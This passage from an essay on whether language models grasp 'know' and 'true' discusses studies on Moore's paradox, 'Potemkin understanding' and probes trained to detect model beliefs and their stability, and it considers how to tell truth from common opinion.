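P(situation | remark) ∝ P(situation) × P(remark | situation)

This means that a situation is a more likely explanation of a remark if the situation was already likely and if someone in it would tend to make that remark. For each of 12 situations, the researchers asked the models to rate how likely Robin would be to make various remarks. Separately, they gave the models a remark and asked how likely Robin was to be in each situation. If a model's judgments came from reasoning about speakers, its two sets of answers should be consistent.

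The models' predictions of what a speaker would say often didn't match their explanations of what a speaker had said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models ruled out her saying "It's safe, but I don't believe it" and predicted that she would say it wasn't safe. But when given that remark to explain, several of them offered this same situation. Across model families, between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations that a model had ruled out for the speaker reappeared among its explanations of the remark. With written reasoning, the figure rose to between 27 and 58 per cent.

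The models' written reasoning suggests that their verdicts have another source. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned which sentences are odd, but not what stating something requires of the speaker.

Part of the mismatch may arise because they reduced each rating to possible or not possible when comparing the answers. That removes the differences between unlikely explanations, which a listener needs to explain a strange remark. Suppose someone in the skywalk situation would make the odd remark once in 100 times, and someone in another, equally common situation once in 10,000 times. It would be fair to say that neither would make the remark, but if you did hear it, the rule above would make the skywalk situation 99 per cent likely, because 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0001)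 is about 0.99.

People's answers might not match either, since people can recognise that a remark is absurd without being able to say who would make it. Collecting the same two sets of ratings from people would show how much consistency to expect. Still, it is reasonable to doubt that a model's judgment of a famous paradox comes from understanding speakers when it starts its reasoning by naming the philosopher who discovered the paradox.

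### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Ryle's examples were people who use a word well but can't describe its use. A language model can have the opposite problem, because its training text is full of descriptions of how words are used. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but did much worse at recognising or producing examples. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but when asked to fill in the missing word of such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme.

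Teachers accept a good explanation of a rhyme scheme as evidence of understanding because someone who can explain one correctly can usually recognise one. The inference is less safe for a model, whose training data may contain the explanation thousands of times. A rhyme scheme is not an epistemic concept, but the same caution applies to "know". A model may produce the correct but partial explanation that people can know only what is true, and still fail to apply it when reasoning about James and Mary.

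Ryle's doctor is a counterexample to the argument's third step, which infers a correct account from mastery. Language models have the account but lack some of the mastery, so they are not counterexamples to that step. They do undermine the practice of treating an account as proof of mastery.

Gettier's cases show how hard it is to design a fair test, because a model asked about Smith and the ten coins can repeat what philosophers have said about him for sixty years. A better test would be to give the model a new story that never mentions knowledge or philosophy, have it continue the story, and count how often it writes that the character "knew". The researcher could then add a line showing that the character was only lucky, and check whether the model writes "happened to be right" instead. People disagree about some of these stories, so the model's answers would mean little without answers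 from people who had read the same ones.

### Training a probe for truth

Another approach is to look at what happens inside a model instead of what it writes. As a model processes a sentence, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict something about the sentence from these numbers. To train one for truth, researchers take these steps:

1. They collect statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden".
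2. They run each statement through the model and record its intermediate numbers.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "true" if the total is high enough.
4. They test the probe on statements that it has not met before.

If the probe does well, the numbers must contain something that correlates with the label "true". In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) cite several studies that found this. They also trained their own probes on 12 models, using statements about where cities are, what medicines are for and what words mean. Each probe classified a statement as true, false or neither. The researchers interpret "true" as a sign that the model believes the statement, and "neither" as a sign that it has suspended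 judgement.

The researchers wanted to measure how well a belief holds up alongside the other things a model accepts. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less secure. They combined each believed statement with others that the model didn't reject, as in "Given that [other statement], Oslo is in Norway", and applied a probe to the result. If the belief held up in 88 out of 100 combinations, its stability was 0.88.

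That was the typical figure for cities, compared with 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. The researchers also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. In 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than stable beliefs with the same initial probability. So the probes detected something that affects what models later say, not just a pattern in the labels.

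A probe that works on one kind of statement may fail on another. If it was trained only on sentences about cities, it may rely on how strongly a model associates "Oslo" with "Norway". It would then be likely to classify "Oslo is not in Norway" as true, because the same two names appear. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on negated sentences and on subjects it wasn't trained on. A probe that works on all of them is more likely to have detected something general.

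Stories add a further difficulty, because a model reading about John and the book has to keep track of both where the book is and where John thinks it is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* traces the difference to how the model routes information through one shared slot, and finds that the model reuses the same mechanism for what one character thinks another thinks. If this is right, a probe of the shared slot alone could detect "box" without showing whether that is where the book is or where John thinks it is.

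### Truth or common opinion

Even a probe that worked on every subject might detect what the model is ready to say, or what people generally accept, rather than truth. The labels can't distinguish these possibilities, because people label a statement "true" only if they accept it. A probe that follows truth and one that follows the labellers' opinion will agree on every correctly labelled example. The learner who heard about 95 routine cases of "know" had the same problem.

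Suzgun and colleagues checked their labels against Britannica and NASA, so their test can separate truth from a user's mistaken beliefs and from popular myths. But a model that took "true" to mean "what reference works say" would get the same score as one that understood the word.

Researchers could test whether a probe tracks truth or accepted opinion by using, for example, claims that reference works accepted when the model's developers collected its training text, but that scientists have since refuted. A probe that classifies such a claim as true is tracking opinion, or at least can't do better than the opinion of the time. But this doesn't prove that the model has confused truth with acceptance. An astronomer who hasn't heard of last week's discovery will also call the old claim true, even though she understands what "true" means.

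A better kind of claim is one that nobody has an opinion about but a computer can check, such as that a particular twelve-digit number is prime. If a probe trained on cities and medicines could also sort new claims of this kind, it could not be following what people accept. But a probe can't find an answer the model hasn't worked out, so a failure could mean either that the probe had been following opinion or that the model was bad at arithmetic.

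Researchers could also use a story to test whether a model distinguishes what is true from what everyone believes. Suppose everyone in a village believes that the well is clean, the narrator reports that it is poisoned, and no villager ever finds out. A model that has learned what "true" means should write that the villagers' belief is not true. But here the narrator has given the model the facts. If no narrator, measurement or later discovery reveals a shared mistake, the labels will contain it, and a probe that reproduces the labels perfectly will reproduce the mistake.
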